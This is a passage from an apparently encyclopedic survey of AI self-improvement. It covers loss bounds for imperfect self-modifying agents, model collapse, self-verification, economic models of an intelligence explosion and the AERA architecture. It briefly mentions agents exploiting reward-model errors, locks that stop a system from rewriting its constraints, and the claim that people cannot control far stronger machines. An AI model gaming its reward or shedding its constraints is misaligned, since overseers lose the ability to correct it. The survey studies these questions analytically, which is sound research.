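The proof assumes that the agent makes the best choice at every step. In *Performance of Bounded-Rational Agents With the Ability to Self-Modify*, Tětek, Sklenka and Gavenčiak (2020) worked out what happens when the agent is slightly imperfect in one of four ways: it makes slightly suboptimal choices, has slightly wrong goals, holds slightly wrong beliefs about what it will observe next, or discounts the future too heavily.

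The table gives the most utility that each kind of agent can lose, looking ahead from step *t*. For suboptimal choices, ε is the error in the agent's expected total utility, while for goals and beliefs it is the error at each step. γ* is the correct discount factor. The first three examples use γ = 0.9, so the most an agent could lose in them is 10.

| Imperfection | Largest loss | Example | Grows with time? |
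|---|---|---|---|
| Suboptimal choices | ε/γ^(*t* − 1), up to 1/(1 − γ) | With ε = 0.1, 0.1 at step 1 and all 10 by step 45 | Yes, exponentially |
| Wrong goals | 2ε/(1 − γ) | With ε = 0.01, 0.2 | No |
| Wrong beliefs | 2/(1 − γ) − 2/(1 − γ(1 − ε)) | With ε = 0.01, about 1.7 | No |
| Too much discounting | About (2γ*^*k* − 1)/(1 − γ*), where *k* = −1/log₂ γ | With γ = 0.9 and γ* = 0.99, about 87 out of 100 | No |

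Suboptimal choices compound because an error that is small after discounting can be a large loss later. Suppose an agent has a discount factor of 0.9 and a maximum utility of 10, and its permitted error is ε = 0.1, or 1% of that maximum. It works perfectly for 44 steps and then becomes a version that never earns anything again. At the start, the lost utility is worth only 0.9⁴⁴ × 10, or about 0.097, which is within the permitted error. Measured from step 45, the loss is the full 10.

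In general, a loss of δ at step *t* is discounted to γ^(*t* − 1) × δ at the start. The agent's error at the start is at most ε, so δ can be as large as ε/γ^(*t* − 1). An agent that couldn't rewrite itself would keep the same standard of choice at every step and never lose more than ε. A more patient agent deteriorates more slowly. With γ = 0.99 and the same 1% error, the loss can become total after about 460 steps instead of 45.

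The other three errors don't compound, because those agents still choose perfectly by their own standards. An agent with a slightly wrong goal takes slightly wrong actions, but it would consider a successor with a different goal worse than itself and reject it. Its thousandth version therefore has the same error as its first. The loss can still be large. For example, the impatient agent in the table might give up all utility after the first six or seven steps to get more during those steps.

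Tětek and colleagues' results are worst cases and don't imply that every imperfect agent will do this badly. Their model lets the agent make any change to itself at any time and allows no outside correction. The loss also matters only to someone who cares about the distant future more than the agent does. That is realistic, because designers may add discounting only to make planning manageable on a limited computer.

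The results for wrong goals and wrong beliefs assume perfect choices, which no limited system makes, so they are less reassuring than they look. Tětek and colleagues find that if an agent has several of these imperfections and suboptimal choice is one of them, its possible loss grows exponentially. The agent might do better if it knew how unreliable its choices were and avoided rewriting itself, but its reasoning about this would be unreliable too.

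### Many small gains and a few large losses

Compounding can also be a problem when most changes are good. Suppose that nine in ten of the changes a system adopts raise its performance by 2%, and one in ten lowers it by 20%. If the effects multiply, a typical run of 100 changes leaves performance at

1.02⁹⁰ × 0.8¹⁰ ≈ 0.64

of its starting level, a fall of 36%. If the harmful changes cost 15% instead, performance rises by about 17% over 100 changes, or less than 0.2% per change. A system that made only the good kind of change would improve more than sevenfold.

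If a harmful change lowers performance by 17%, the average change still raises it by 0.1%, so a system that judged changes only by their average effect would accept them. Yet a typical run of 100 changes would lower its performance by about 8%. The average is positive because a few lucky runs do extremely well, but a system that goes through only one run will probably not get one of those.

Catching even some of the bad changes makes a large difference. In the original example, if a test rejects half of the changes that reduce performance by 20% and none of the good ones, performance nearly doubles after 100 proposed changes instead of falling by 36%. Undoing bad changes has the same effect if the system notices the harm soon enough.

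The example assumes that the system's ability to judge changes stays the same. Yampolskiy worries about bugs that don't affect performance at first. These are hard to detect and can build up over generations, as mutations do. Eventually they may cause the system to misjudge its successors and approve more bad changes. He also reports the AI researcher Hugo de Garis's concern that nothing in the system judges its top-level structures, so it has no good way to assess changes to them.

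### What a program can gain unaided

A second limit on self-improvement concerns information. In June 2008 the data-compression researcher Matt Mahoney asked on SL4, a mailing list about advanced AI, whether anyone had a model of recursive self-improvement. His post, *Is there a model for RSI?* (Mahoney, 2008), ruled out programs selected by an outside test and programs that receive outside information on how to improve. Three months later he posted a draft paper that defined a self-improving program as one that outputs a better program for the same goal, which outputs a better one still, and so on forever.

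According to Yampolskiy, Mahoney then proved that the *algorithmic complexity* of the *n*th program grows no faster than log *n*. The algorithmic complexity of an object, also called its Kolmogorov complexity, is the length of the shortest program that produces it. Running the first program produces the second, running the second produces the third, and so on. A description of the *n*th program therefore needs little more than the first program and the number *n*, which takes about log₂ *n* bits to write, or about 20 bits after a million generations. Yampolskiy concludes that the gain in knowledge would be very limited in practice.

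Peter de Blanc, another member of the list, gave an example of how complexity can grow. A machine makes copies of itself and adds one to the model number each time. There are only finitely many machines of any given complexity, so an endless series of different machines must eventually include a more complex one. But a higher model number doesn't make a machine more capable. McCabe (2008) replied that a billion PCs are only slightly more complex than one PC in this sense, though they can do far more.

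Yudkowsky's essay *Complexity and Intelligence* develops the objection with the example of a short program that simulates the evolution of 10⁴⁴ organisms and prints out the winner. However intricate the winner looks, its algorithmic complexity is no greater than the program's. Adding random changes to the simulation would raise the complexity much faster, but would hardly improve the organisms. A closed system may therefore be able to improve itself even though it can't gain much algorithmic complexity.

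Algorithmic complexity also ignores running time. A commenter on the LessWrong post *contra anton on kolmogorov complexity and recursive self* compares two versions of AlphaZero, a program that learned Go by playing against itself. One has played a single game and the other 10²⁰. Their complexity is almost the same, because their code differs only in the few characters that give the number of games. But anyone who wants a strong opponent today needs the second version. When time is limited, the work a system has already done makes it more capable, even if that work adds almost no complexity.

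The same point answers an impossibility proof by Yampolskiy. Suppose a program can't solve a problem and rewrites itself until it can. The rewriting was part of its computation, so it could solve the problem all along, which is a contradiction. The proof equates what a program can do now with what it could do after a long computation.

Mahoney's bound limits what a system can learn about the world. If someone flips a coin and hides it, no amount of self-improvement will reveal how it landed. The bound assumes that the system receives nothing from outside, and Mahoney meant this strictly. *A model of RSI* (Denis, 2008) quotes a message in which he wrote that the agents must know from the start what their goal is, how to compute it and how to test their progress. He also conceded that, under his definitions, a program that rewrites itself is no different from an ordinary program that would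 do better with more time. McCabe thought the issue didn't matter in practice, because any real device takes in a huge amount of complex data.

### Training on one's own output

Language models raise a similar question, because a model can write as much training data for its successor as its owners can afford. Zenil, Uthamacumaran and Ozelim (2026), in *Large Language Models are Shannon Lossy Compressors Not Solomonoff Induction Estimators*, show that this isn't enough for improvement. Let *Q* be the probabilities of the old model's various outputs, and *R* those of a successor that learns to predict them. The successor's average prediction error, in the standard logarithmic measure, is

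H(*Q*) + D(*Q* ‖ *R*)

H(*Q*) measures how unpredictable the old model's outputs are, and training the successor can't change it. D(*Q* ‖ *R*) measures how far the successor's probabilities are from the old model's, and is zero only when they match. Perfect training therefore gives the successor the same probabilities as the old model. If the old model answers a question correctly 60% of the time, so will the successor.

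Real training uses a finite sample, which makes matters worse. Zenil and colleagues consider a simple model in which each generation adopts the exact frequencies of *N* outputs from the previous one. On average, diversity (the chance that two random outputs differ) falls by a fraction 1/*N* each generation. With 100 samples, about 37% of the diversity remains after 100 generations. Rare outputs are especially likely to disappear. An output with a 1% probability has a 37% chance of not appearing among 100 samples, and if it doesn't appear, no later generation can produce it.

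This is a simple case of *model collapse*, in which models degrade as each generation trains on the output of earlier ones. Zhang and colleagues treat collapse as a serious obstacle to self-improvement. They cite 2024 experiments by Shumailov and colleagues, and a result by Dohmatob and colleagues that even a tiny share of synthetic data can stop a model from benefiting from a larger training set. Zenil and colleagues, who review a wider range of results, report that models tend to collapse when new synthetic data replaces the old data, but that researchers have prevented this by keeping the earlier data or by correcting or editing the synthetic data. The training procedure therefore seems to matter more than the share of synthetic data.

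Outside data can also prevent collapse. If a share α of each generation's data comes from a fixed outside source and the rest from the previous model, each update multiplies the remaining error by 1 − α. Zenil and colleagues show that α can shrink towards zero as long as the sum of the shares grows without limit, correcting an earlier claim that α must stay above some minimum. With shares of 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 and so on, 1% of the original error remains after 99 generations, and the error keeps shrinking towards zero. With shares of 1/4, 1/9, 1/16 and so on, the error never falls below half its original size. If each generation uses a finite sample, the samples must also grow fast enough to keep random noise small compared with the correction from the outside data.

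The argument about copying assumes that the successor's only task is to reproduce the old model's outputs. It doesn't apply when something independent selects among those outputs. A Go program can generate all of its own games, but the rules determine who won. A proof checker rejects invalid proofs regardless of the model's confidence, and timing rewritten code shows whether it runs faster. All of these loops can run without people or human-made data.

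Go also shows how computation can make implicit knowledge usable. The rules already determine the best move in every position, but a player who knows only the rules can't find it. Zenil and colleagues illustrate this with a search for a prize in one of 1,024 boxes, where finding the prize takes 10 bits of information. A searcher with time to open only half of the boxes gains 5.5 bits on average, while one who can open them all gains 10. The boxes contain the same information in both cases, but the second searcher can use more of it.

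Zenil and colleagues conclude that self-improvement needs a process that builds explicit hypotheses, such as programs or equations, and tests them. A neural network that does this would meet the requirement. They consider Fable and Astra, two systems from leading AI developers, better candidates than purely statistical language models, though still limited. Their paper's full title states that self-improvement is "not near" without such a process. Because they think developers are already adopting this approach, the title is a weaker objection to current AI than it sounds.

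### Feedback, coverage and scale

Schaul (2024), in *Boundless Socratic Learning with Language Games*, asks what a closed system would need to keep improving. An observer outside the system measures the agent's performance, but can't send the results in. The agent therefore has to learn from a substitute inside the system, such as a reward function or a critic. Schaul gives three conditions:

- **Feedback.** The substitute has to give the agent enough information to learn from, and it has to remain aligned with what the observer wants.
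- **Coverage.** The agent has to keep generating experience that is broad enough to include everything the observer cares about. Good feedback doesn't ensure this, because the agent may never try the behaviour that the feedback would favour.
- **Scale.** The agent needs enough memory and computing power.

Schaul mostly sets the third condition aside because he assumes computing power will keep growing, an assumption examined in economic models of AI research. He argues that if the other two conditions hold, a closed system can go far beyond its initial data.

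Schaul's example is an agent that writes mathematical proofs. The system contains a proof checker, a collection of theorems and conjectures, and an initially empty list of lemmas. The agent earns one point for each new proof the checker accepts, and it can add its own lemmas to the list. The observer wants only a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about prime numbers that was still open when he wrote. As the agent collects reusable lemmas, it can prove more theorems, and it may eventually prove the one the observer wants. This is compatible with Mahoney's bound because the axioms already imply every theorem the agent proves.

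Schaul finds that none of the usual training signals for language models would be enough in a closed system. Predicting the next word of human text keeps a model tied to real data, but it isn't what users want and doesn't help the model go beyond that data. Human ratings reflect what people want, but they come from outside the system. Engineers can train a reward model to imitate those ratings, but the agent may learn to exploit the reward model's mistakes, and nothing in the system can correct them. Schaul acknowledges that mathematics avoids most of this difficulty with feedback.

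Schaul proposes having the agent play many narrow "language games", such as debates or negotiations, each with its own rules and score. A reliable score is easier to design for one game than for everything. Another critic would choose which games are worth playing, and could judge them after the agent has played for a while, when bad effects are easier to see. This approach makes the problem easier, but the critic still has to stay aligned with the observer. Outside the thought experiment, Schaul expects people to keep checking the system.

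### When checking is easier than producing

A model can give itself useful feedback if it is better at recognising good answers than at producing them. Suppose it solves a certain kind of problem 30% of the time. If it makes eight independent attempts at each problem, at least one will be right about 94% of the time. If the model can pick out the right answers, it can train on them and learn to solve such problems at the first attempt. If it can't, and trains on all eight, it will still be right only 30% of the time. Problems it never solves add nothing in either case, which is Schaul's coverage condition.

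*Theoretical Modeling of Large Language Model Self-Improvement Training Dynamics Through Solver-Verifier Gap* (Sun, Liang and colleagues, 2025) builds a mathematical model of self-training around this difference and fits it to experimental results to estimate how far a language model can improve. *Self-Improvement in Language Models* (2024) treats the improvement as mainly computational. Training "sharpens" the model, making it more certain of its better answers, and needs no outside feedback. This is another way to make implicit knowledge usable, but it requires that the model can already tell which answers are better.

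Language models have also shown real but limited gains. *Self-Improvement of Large Language Models* (2026) describes a study in which models trained on their own feedback reliably improved on the original model. They then stopped improving, even with more computing power, and remained worse than models trained with correct outside labels. Zhang and colleagues report that models that criticise and revise their own answers usually stop improving after a few rounds.

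The success of self-improvement depends heavily on the quality of the checker. Chen and colleagues rank the available signals, from formal proof checkers at the top to a model's unaided opinion of its own work at the bottom, and find that higher-ranked signals produce stronger self-improvement. Self-training works for code and mathematics, where a program can check the answers, and degrades where no such check exists.

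One study tested nine language models on literary translation in seven language pairs. When the models revised their drafts, the translations became more fluent but not consistently more faithful to the original. The revisions mainly moved the text towards the revising model's own style, so a judge who looked only at fluency would have overestimated the improvement.

Developers have responded by adding outside checks. According to Chen and colleagues, almost every new system for revising answers in 2026 uses one, such as running the code or looking up facts. These checks make the systems less independent but more reliable. A model's own judgment is still somewhat useful for explicit requirements that it can check directly.

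A little outside data can help even when it arrives late. Sun and colleagues find that when such data is limited, using it early or late in self-training makes no significant difference to the final result. This is encouraging because it may be hard to predict when a system will need help. But the finding concerns training on a defined task and may not apply to a system that has already rewritten its goals or its evaluator.

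The hardest case is when the evaluator also has to improve. A program that plays Go can use the same rules forever, but Zenil and colleagues point out that a scientist studying an unfamiliar process may first have to decide what to measure and which instruments to build. A system that does this work on its own has to design the tests that could prove it wrong, and if it designs them badly, it may keep passing them without improving.

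## Economic models of compute and research labour

An AI system that designs good tests for AI research still needs a great deal of computing power to run them. Schaul assumed that the supply of computing power would keep growing, but economists have studied the harder case, in which the number of chips stays fixed while AI does the research that improves AI. They mainly ask whether progress would then speed up or slow down.

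### The growth equation

Most of these models adapt one that the economist Charles Jones published in 1995. Let *A* be the level of AI software. It doubles when a company can run twice as many copies of its AI researchers on the same chips, or makes some other gain that is worth as much. Software improves at the rate

d*A*/d*t* = *A*^(1 − *b*) × *R*^*l*

*R* is research effort (not Burtsev's ratio, which uses the same letter), and the exponent *l* is the return to that effort. At *l* = 1, doubling the effort doubles the speed of progress, and at *l* = 0.5 it raises the speed by only 41%. The exponent *b* measures how fast ideas get harder to find. Dividing both sides by *A* gives the growth rate, *R*^*l* / *A*^*b*, so if *b* = 1, the same effort produces half the growth rate once the software is twice as good.

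As long as people do the research, *R* depends on hiring. Once AI does all of it, *R* rises in proportion to *A*, because better software means more AI researchers on the same chips. With suitable units the growth rate becomes

*A*^(*l* − *b*)

and there are three cases:

- If *l* is greater than *b*, growth accelerates as the software improves.
- If they are equal, growth is exponential at a steady rate.
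- If *l* is less than *b*, growth slows down, though it never quite stops.

Each doubling takes 2^(*b* − *l*) times as long as the one before. Suppose *b* is 1 and the first doubling takes six months. At *l* = 1.2, each doubling takes about 13% less time than the last, so the tenth takes less than two months. Infinitely many doublings would take a total of about 7.7 times as long as the first, or just under four years. At *l* = 0.8, each doubling takes about 15% longer than the last, and the tenth takes 21 months.

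No real system could follow the first case to its end. The thirtieth doubling would take about three days and make the software a billion times better than at the start. But training a new AI system from scratch takes months, as Eth and Davidson (2025) point out in *Will AI R&D automation cause a software intelligence explosion?* Software must also have some limit, since no program will make a pocket calculator think like an expert. The equation can help show whether growth is accelerating now, but not where it ends.

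Economists usually assume that *l* is at most 1, because doubling research inputs may not double discoveries. A factory that doubles all its inputs can at least double its output by doing everything twice. Trammell (2026) explains in *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* that research has no such guarantee, because two teams may make the same discovery. If *l* is at most 1, acceleration requires a smaller *b*. For example, *l* = 0.8 with *b* = 0.6 shortens each doubling by the same 13%.

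### Estimating the returns to research

The ratio *r* = *l*/*b* measures the returns to research, and growth accelerates if *r* is above 1. Researchers can estimate *r* from the years before automation. If software grows at a steady rate, *R*^*l* must grow as fast as *A*^*b*, so *r* equals the growth rate of software divided by the growth rate of research effort.

*Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) collects several such estimates, including 0.83 for computer chess, 1.26 for computer vision and 1.89 for language models. The ranges for chess and vision include 1, so neither estimate settles whether growth would accelerate. The range for language models, 1.07 to 3.21, only just excludes 1.

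These figures describe human researchers with a growing supply of chips. Davidson and Houlden (2025), in *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*, adjust an estimate from computer vision to fit automated research on fixed chips:

| Step | Estimate of *r* |
|---|---|
| Training efficiency in computer vision | 1.4 |
| More efficient training also produces more capable models | 2.8 |
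| Fine-tuning, prompting and similar methods add further gains | 4 |
| Computing power for experiments stops growing | 3 |
| Researchers no longer get larger machines, where easy gains were waiting | 1.7 |
| Returns worsen by 2030 as software approaches its limits | 1.2 |

The final estimate is above 1, but it depends heavily on adjustments that are partly guesswork. Without the doubling in the second row, and with the other adjustments kept in the same proportions, *r* would be about 0.6 and progress would slow. Davidson and Houlden therefore give a range of 0.4 to 3.6, and about a 60% chance that progress accelerates at first.

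Their model also includes a ceiling on software. With each doubling, *r* falls by a fixed amount, reaching zero at the ceiling. If *r* starts at 1.2 and the ceiling is 36 doublings away, growth accelerates for the first six doublings and then slows.

Even a short acceleration could matter a great deal, because automation itself would suddenly speed up progress. Davidson and Houlden imagine a company that replaces each researcher with 30 equally capable AIs, each thinking 30 times as fast. They guess that its software would then improve about eight times as fast as in recent years, with a range of 2 to 32. They put the probability that the company would make more than three years of AI progress in one year at about 60%, and more than ten years at about 20%. Since they credit software with half of recent progress, three years of AI progress would require six years' worth of software gains.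 At eight times the recent pace, the company would make those gains within a year even without further acceleration, as long as progress didn't slow down much.

### Research that needs experiments

So far *R* has depended only on the number of researchers. AI researchers also need computing power to test their ideas, so *R* should depend on both labour *L* and experimental compute *K*. A fixed *K* might limit progress, depending on how well labour can replace compute.

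In the *fixed-proportions* case, each researcher needs one cluster of chips and cannot work without it, so a laboratory with 100 researchers and 100 clusters gains nothing from another 900 researchers. In the *Cobb-Douglas* case, research output is *R* = *K*^γ × *L*^(1 − γ), where *K* is compute, *L* is labour and γ is the weight on compute. More labour always raises output, but less than proportionally. The elasticity of substitution, σ, measures how easily one input can replace the other. It is 0 for fixed proportions and 1 for Cobb-Douglas. Below 1, the inputs are complements, and adding more of one while the other stays fixed raises output only up to a limit. Above 1, they are substitutes, and enough labour can make up for a lack of compute.

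The table shows what happens to research effort when labour grows and compute doesn't, if the two have equal weight and research effort starts at 1. The last column gives the condition for runaway growth that Whitfill and Wu (2025) derive in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*

| σ | Effort with 10 times the labour | With 1,000 times the labour | Runaway growth requires |
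|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (fixed proportions) | 1 | 1 | *b* below 0 |
| 0.5 (complements) | 1.8 | Just under 2 | *b* below 0 |
| 1 (Cobb-Douglas) | 3.2 | 32 | *l* above 2*b* |
| 2 (substitutes) | 4.3 | 266 | *l* above *b* |

If compute and research labour are complements, research effort reaches a limit however many AI researchers the company runs. Growth can then accelerate only if ideas get *easier* to find as software improves. Whitfill and Wu consider this fairly implausible, since human researchers alone could then have set off an explosion. In the Cobb-Douglas case, acceleration is harder to achieve than before but still possible. With *b* = 1 and *l* = 1.2, each doubling would take 32% longer than the last, instead of 13% less time.

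Davidson and Houlden use the Cobb-Douglas form, which is why 900 times the labour speeds up research by far less than a factor of 900. With equal weights, thinking 30 times as fast multiplies the speed of research by √30, or about 5.5. Having 30 times as many researchers multiplies it by only 2.8, because they partly duplicate each other's work. Together these give a speed-up of about 15, roughly twice the figure Davidson and Houlden adopt after considering other evidence.

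### Evidence from four laboratories

Whitfill and Wu tried to measure σ from how much compute and labour AI companies bought as prices changed. If the price of compute halves relative to wages, a company that needs compute and labour in fixed proportions will keep the same amount of compute per employee. In the Cobb-Douglas case, it will double that amount, and if it can substitute more easily than that, it will more than double it. The study's yearly data start in 2014 for DeepMind, 2016 for OpenAI, 2022 for Anthropic and 2023 for DeepSeek, and run to 2024, so the sample is small.

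Compute became much cheaper relative to researchers over this period, and companies bought far more of it per employee. The first version of the model gives σ = 2.58, so halving the relative price of compute raises compute per employee about sixfold. On this estimate, labour and compute are strong substitutes, and a fixed supply of chips would not prevent runaway growth.

The second version counts experiments instead of raw compute, because researchers may need larger experiments to learn anything useful about the best models as those models grow. Whitfill and Wu divide a company's research compute by the compute used to train its models, which gives the number of experiments it could run at the largest scale. Training runs grew so fast that each of these experiments became more expensive relative to a researcher's wage, even though chips became cheaper. Companies still spent a growing share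 of their money on compute, which suggests that experiments and researchers are complements. The estimate of σ is −0.10. The model doesn't allow negative values, but this estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero, the case in which experiments and researchers must be used in fixed proportions.

The same purchases therefore support opposite conclusions, depending on whether the useful unit is a chip or a large experiment. The version based on chips uses better data. But if it were correct, adding the size of training runs to the calculation should not have changed the result, and the result changed enormously.

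The data for both versions are poor. Whitfill and Wu had one press report on how OpenAI divided its compute in 2024. It put research compute at a third of training compute, and they applied that ratio to every company in every year. The exact ratio doesn't affect the estimates, but a changing ratio would. This matters most for the second version, because a constant ratio means that the number of large experiments never changes. The first version's result also depends on how Whitfill and Wu calculate the price of compute. With a different method, σ falls to 0.89, which is too close to 1 to show whether the inputs are substitutes or complements.

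### Adding up the feedback loops

Whitfill and Wu are also among the nine economists who wrote *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026), which first appeared in July 2026. Two of the nine explain in a note for METR (2026) that they want to forecast AI capabilities and to know whether to expect an acceleration. The paper avoids "recursive self-improvement" as a technical term because people use it so inconsistently. It instead studies "self-sustaining acceleration", in which AI speeds up its own progress without any growth in outside inputs such as staff or chips.

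They draw each influence as an arrow and give it a strength, the percentage change in one quantity when another rises by 1%. Better algorithms make models more capable, and more capable models find better algorithms. Multiplying the strengths along this loop gives its total strength. Better algorithms also affect later discoveries directly, usually by leaving fewer easy ones. Progress accelerates if the direct effect and the loop's strength add up to more than 1. In the growth equation, the direct effect is 1 − *b* and the loop's strength is *l*, so the condition is again that *l* exceeds *b*.

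The advantage of this method is that the strengths can change and the loops can multiply. Cunningham and colleagues add several complications:

- Shortages of people, experiments, chips or data can weaken an arrow as the other inputs grow.
- AI may become much better at AI research without becoming much better at other work. The loop needs only the first kind of ability, so software could accelerate while the wider economy doesn't.
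- AI may help with only some parts of research, which would produce a temporary "growth spurt". If training has two steps that use equal amounts of compute and AI makes one of them free, the whole process becomes only twice as efficient.
- More capable AI earns more money, which buys more chips and data.

The last of these could sustain an acceleration even if the software loop is too weak to do so alone. *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) simulates an economy with such loops. When AI does all software research and 5% of the work in other sectors, the model reaches a singularity within six years. Bottlenecks don't change this result, as long as AI takes over tasks fast enough.

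### Is the loop strong enough yet?

Cunningham and colleagues make a rough estimate of the software loop using the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. They assume that algorithms become three times as efficient each year and that research inputs also triple, so the returns to research are 1. Each doubling of efficiency must then double research effort to produce the next one. Judging from past models, doubling efficiency raises the index by about 4.5 points. Growth will therefore accelerate if each point raises research effort by at least 15%.

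The observed gain in research effort seems to be lower than 15% per point. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points above Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in February 2025. In a survey that Anthropic published in April 2026, its engineers estimated that Claude made them about four times as productive. Even if that estimate were accurate and Claude 3.7 Sonnet had provided no benefit, the gain would be only 9% per point. A gain of 15% per point would have multiplied research effort by about nine over the 16 points. Cunningham and colleagues think the fourfold estimate is probably too high, but they also think the gain per point has been rising, so they don't rule out a self-sustaining acceleration in the near future.

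The comparison is not decisive, because the 15% threshold depends on how fast algorithms have been improving. Cunningham and colleagues list an estimate by Anson Ho of Epoch AI that puts this improvement at tenfold a year, counting every stage of building a model. With their other numbers unchanged, this rate would raise the returns to research to 2.1 and lower the threshold to about 7%, so 9% would be enough. On the other hand, OpenAI reported that the share of its research compute devoted to internal coding by AI grew 100-fold in six months. If research inputs are growing much faster than threefold a year, the returns are lower and the threshold is higher.

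Cunningham and colleagues therefore ask AI companies to publish, above all, how fast their algorithms are improving, how they divide research spending among staff, data, experiments and running AI models, and how much of their technical progress comes from AI. To find out whether labour can replace compute, companies could give teams randomly chosen amounts of each. Because that would be expensive, they could instead ask research managers how much faster they would progress with twice the researchers, twice the compute, or both. If doubling either one alone would barely help but doubling both would help a lot, labour and compute are complements.

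Tadepalli reaches a closer verdict with a different model. He separates *capability*, the share of research tasks that AI can do at all, from *efficiency*, the amount of work it gets from each chip on those tasks. Treating research as a single quantity would imply that enough first-year computer science students could outdo one of the best AI researchers, which he finds implausible. An explosion requires both capability and efficiency to improve fast enough. If people still have to do 20% of the work and every task is indispensable, even unlimited AI labour can speed up research at most fivefold. If AI can do every task but the chips can run only 100 AI researchers, the company gains only 100 researchers.

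Tadepalli estimates returns of 3.45 for capability and 1.07 for efficiency, both of which must exceed 1 for an explosion to occur. An explosion occurs in 49% of 200,000 random draws of the uncertain inputs, but he warns against reading this figure as a probability. The model also leaves out the compute needed for training and experiments, so it doesn't show whether those requirements would stop an explosion.

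His more useful result is that the rate of efficiency progress is the input most worth measuring next. Learning its true value would remove 45% of the uncertainty about whether an explosion occurs, while learning all the other inputs together would remove 24%. An explosion occurs in none of the fifth of draws with the slowest efficiency progress, compared with 85% of the fifth with the fastest.

### Energy and hardware limits

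Physical limits might rule out runaway growth whatever the returns to research. Jafari, Ozcinar and Anbarjafari (2025), in *A Mathematical Framework for AI Singularity*, derive conditions under which they do. If *I* is an AI system's capability, then

d*I*/d*t* ≤ Φ(*I*) × φ

The second factor, φ, depends on how much information the hardware can process each second. The lowest of three limits sets this rate: usable power, memory bandwidth, and the bandwidth for moving data in and out. The power limit is based on Landauer's principle, under which erasing one bit takes at least about 3 × 10⁻²¹ joules at room temperature. Cooling also uses power. If a cooling system removes four joules of heat for each joule of electricity it uses, at most 80% of the power is left for computing.

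The first factor, Φ(*I*), describes how much existing capability speeds up further improvement. Jafari and colleagues prove that if φ has a fixed maximum and Φ(*I*) grows no faster than in proportion to *I*, capability can't become infinite in a finite time. If Φ(*I*) = *I*, for instance, capability grows at most exponentially. But if Φ(*I*) = *I*^1.2, the upper bound becomes infinite at a finite date, so the theorem doesn't rule out capability becoming infinite in a finite time.

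That exponent plays the same role as 1 − *b* + *l* in the growth equation, so requiring it to be at most 1 means requiring *l* to be at most *b*. Energy and bandwidth limit how many operations a computer performs, but better software gets more from each operation. The theorem therefore can't exclude runaway growth without an assumption about the returns to research, and those returns are the main point in dispute. Jafari and colleagues propose checking this assumption by estimating the exponent from records of power, bandwidth and benchmark scores. Even if the exponent is 1 or less, exponential growth could still be very fast.

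A limit on software efficiency would certainly stop growth, but estimates of that limit are largely guesswork. Davidson and Houlden start from an estimate that a human lifetime of learning takes about 10²⁴ operations. They suppose that training the first AI able to automate AI research will take 10²⁸, so matching human learning would make training 10,000 times as efficient. Training could become more efficient still, because people learn from limited and often irrelevant data. Davidson and Houlden's final estimate is that efficiency could improve by a factor of 10⁶ to 10¹⁶.

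### Do the bottlenecks bind?

The most direct evidence for a bottleneck comes from an experiment in which METR paid for AI agents to speed up the training of NanoGPT, a small language model. According to Cunningham and colleagues, the agents found their first improvements cheaply but made little further progress after spending a few thousand dollars. Each 1% gain from human contributors cost about $2,500, and their returns diminished much more slowly. The agents' results come from a single run, but they are consistent with AI finding the easy improvements quickly and then getting stuck.

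Adding more agents may not solve this. Trammell stresses that it is hard to divide research among many workers and recombine the results, and Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) reports his conclusion that this difficulty could delay or even prevent a singularity. Making each AI think faster is a partial remedy because it doesn't create duplicate work.

A shortage of compute may also slow research less than models that treat compute and labour as complements suggest. Davidson and Houlden cite interviews in which AI researchers estimated that they would progress only 40% more slowly with a tenth of the compute. These estimates seem to favour the view that labour can make up for missing experiments, but they also fit a model with σ = 0.5, *l* = 1 and a small weight on compute, in which unlimited labour could speed up research by no more than 13.5 times. In that case, a company's research would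 accelerate dramatically before the bottleneck stopped the acceleration, so early data could easily mislead the company about later progress.

Eth and Davidson find possible workarounds for both the months needed for training and the compute needed for experiments. One is that better algorithms reduce the compute needed for each training run or experiment, so the same chips can run more of them. Whitfill and Wu's second version implies that this wouldn't help if experiments have to match the size of the best models. Better algorithms would improve the experiments and those models by the same proportion, so the number of full-scale experiments would stay the same.

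The remaining possibility is to learn more from small experiments. If a test at a thousandth of full scale reliably predicts the full-scale result, a company can run a thousand tests for the price of one at full scale. Human researchers already do this to some extent, so it would weaken the bottleneck only if AI kept getting better at it. But some improvements work only at large scale, so a small test could reject a change that would have been valuable in a large model. Gundlach and colleagues, whose results Cunningham and colleagues discuss, found that algorithms for initial training improved by about 2.5 times a year at the largest scale, but by only 1.5 times at small scale.

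Cunningham and colleagues suggest that this pattern may partly reflect what researchers were looking for. Researchers' supply of chips kept growing, so they had good reason to develop algorithms for larger machines. If the supply were fixed, they or their AI systems might look for algorithms that make better use of small training runs, as university laboratories already do.

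## A system built on bounded rationality: AERA

A self-improving machine has to choose how to use its limited processor time, many times a second, while it is busy with other work. Nivel and colleagues built AERA, short for Autocatalytic Endogenous Reflective Architecture, to handle this problem. It is autocatalytic because its normal running creates and removes its own components, endogenous because it acts on its own goals and knowledge instead of direct commands, and reflective because it can inspect its own structure. Their 2013 report, *Bounded Recursive Self-Improvement*, describes the design and a prototype that learned to conduct an interview.

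### Three bounds

The designers wanted a controller for robots, power grids and other machinery that would keep adapting after it left the laboratory, with nobody reprogramming it. They call its autonomy bounded in three senses:

- Its mission sets goals it has to reach and constraints it has to respect.
- Its architecture puts some components out of its reach. The main example is the management of its motivations, because a machine that could rewrite those could also drop its constraints.
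- Its resources and knowledge are limited, like those of any physical system.

The first two bounds are design decisions, while the third is a fact about machines. The second exists to protect the first. Everitt and colleagues proved that a perfectly rational agent of the right kind would preserve its goals without such a lock, but a limited agent may misjudge a change.

Chen and colleagues' survey uses "bounded" in a different sense, for improvement measured against a fixed outside evaluator. AERA is also bounded in this sense because it can't change the formula that scores its components.

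Bas Steunebrink, one of AERA's designers, gave a different list of bounds in a 2017 talk: tasks, ethics, and resources and knowledge. Ethics replaced the locked components. He added that the bounds might be unknown in advance and change over time, which a fixed lock can't accommodate. He also argued that people can't control a machine much more powerful than themselves, so it would have to control itself, and its ethical values would have to become stable before it became that powerful.

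### What scarcity requires

Nivel and colleagues derive many of AERA's requirements from AIKR, the assumption that the system never has enough knowledge or resources for its tasks.

- It has to control its attention, because it receives more input than it has time to process.
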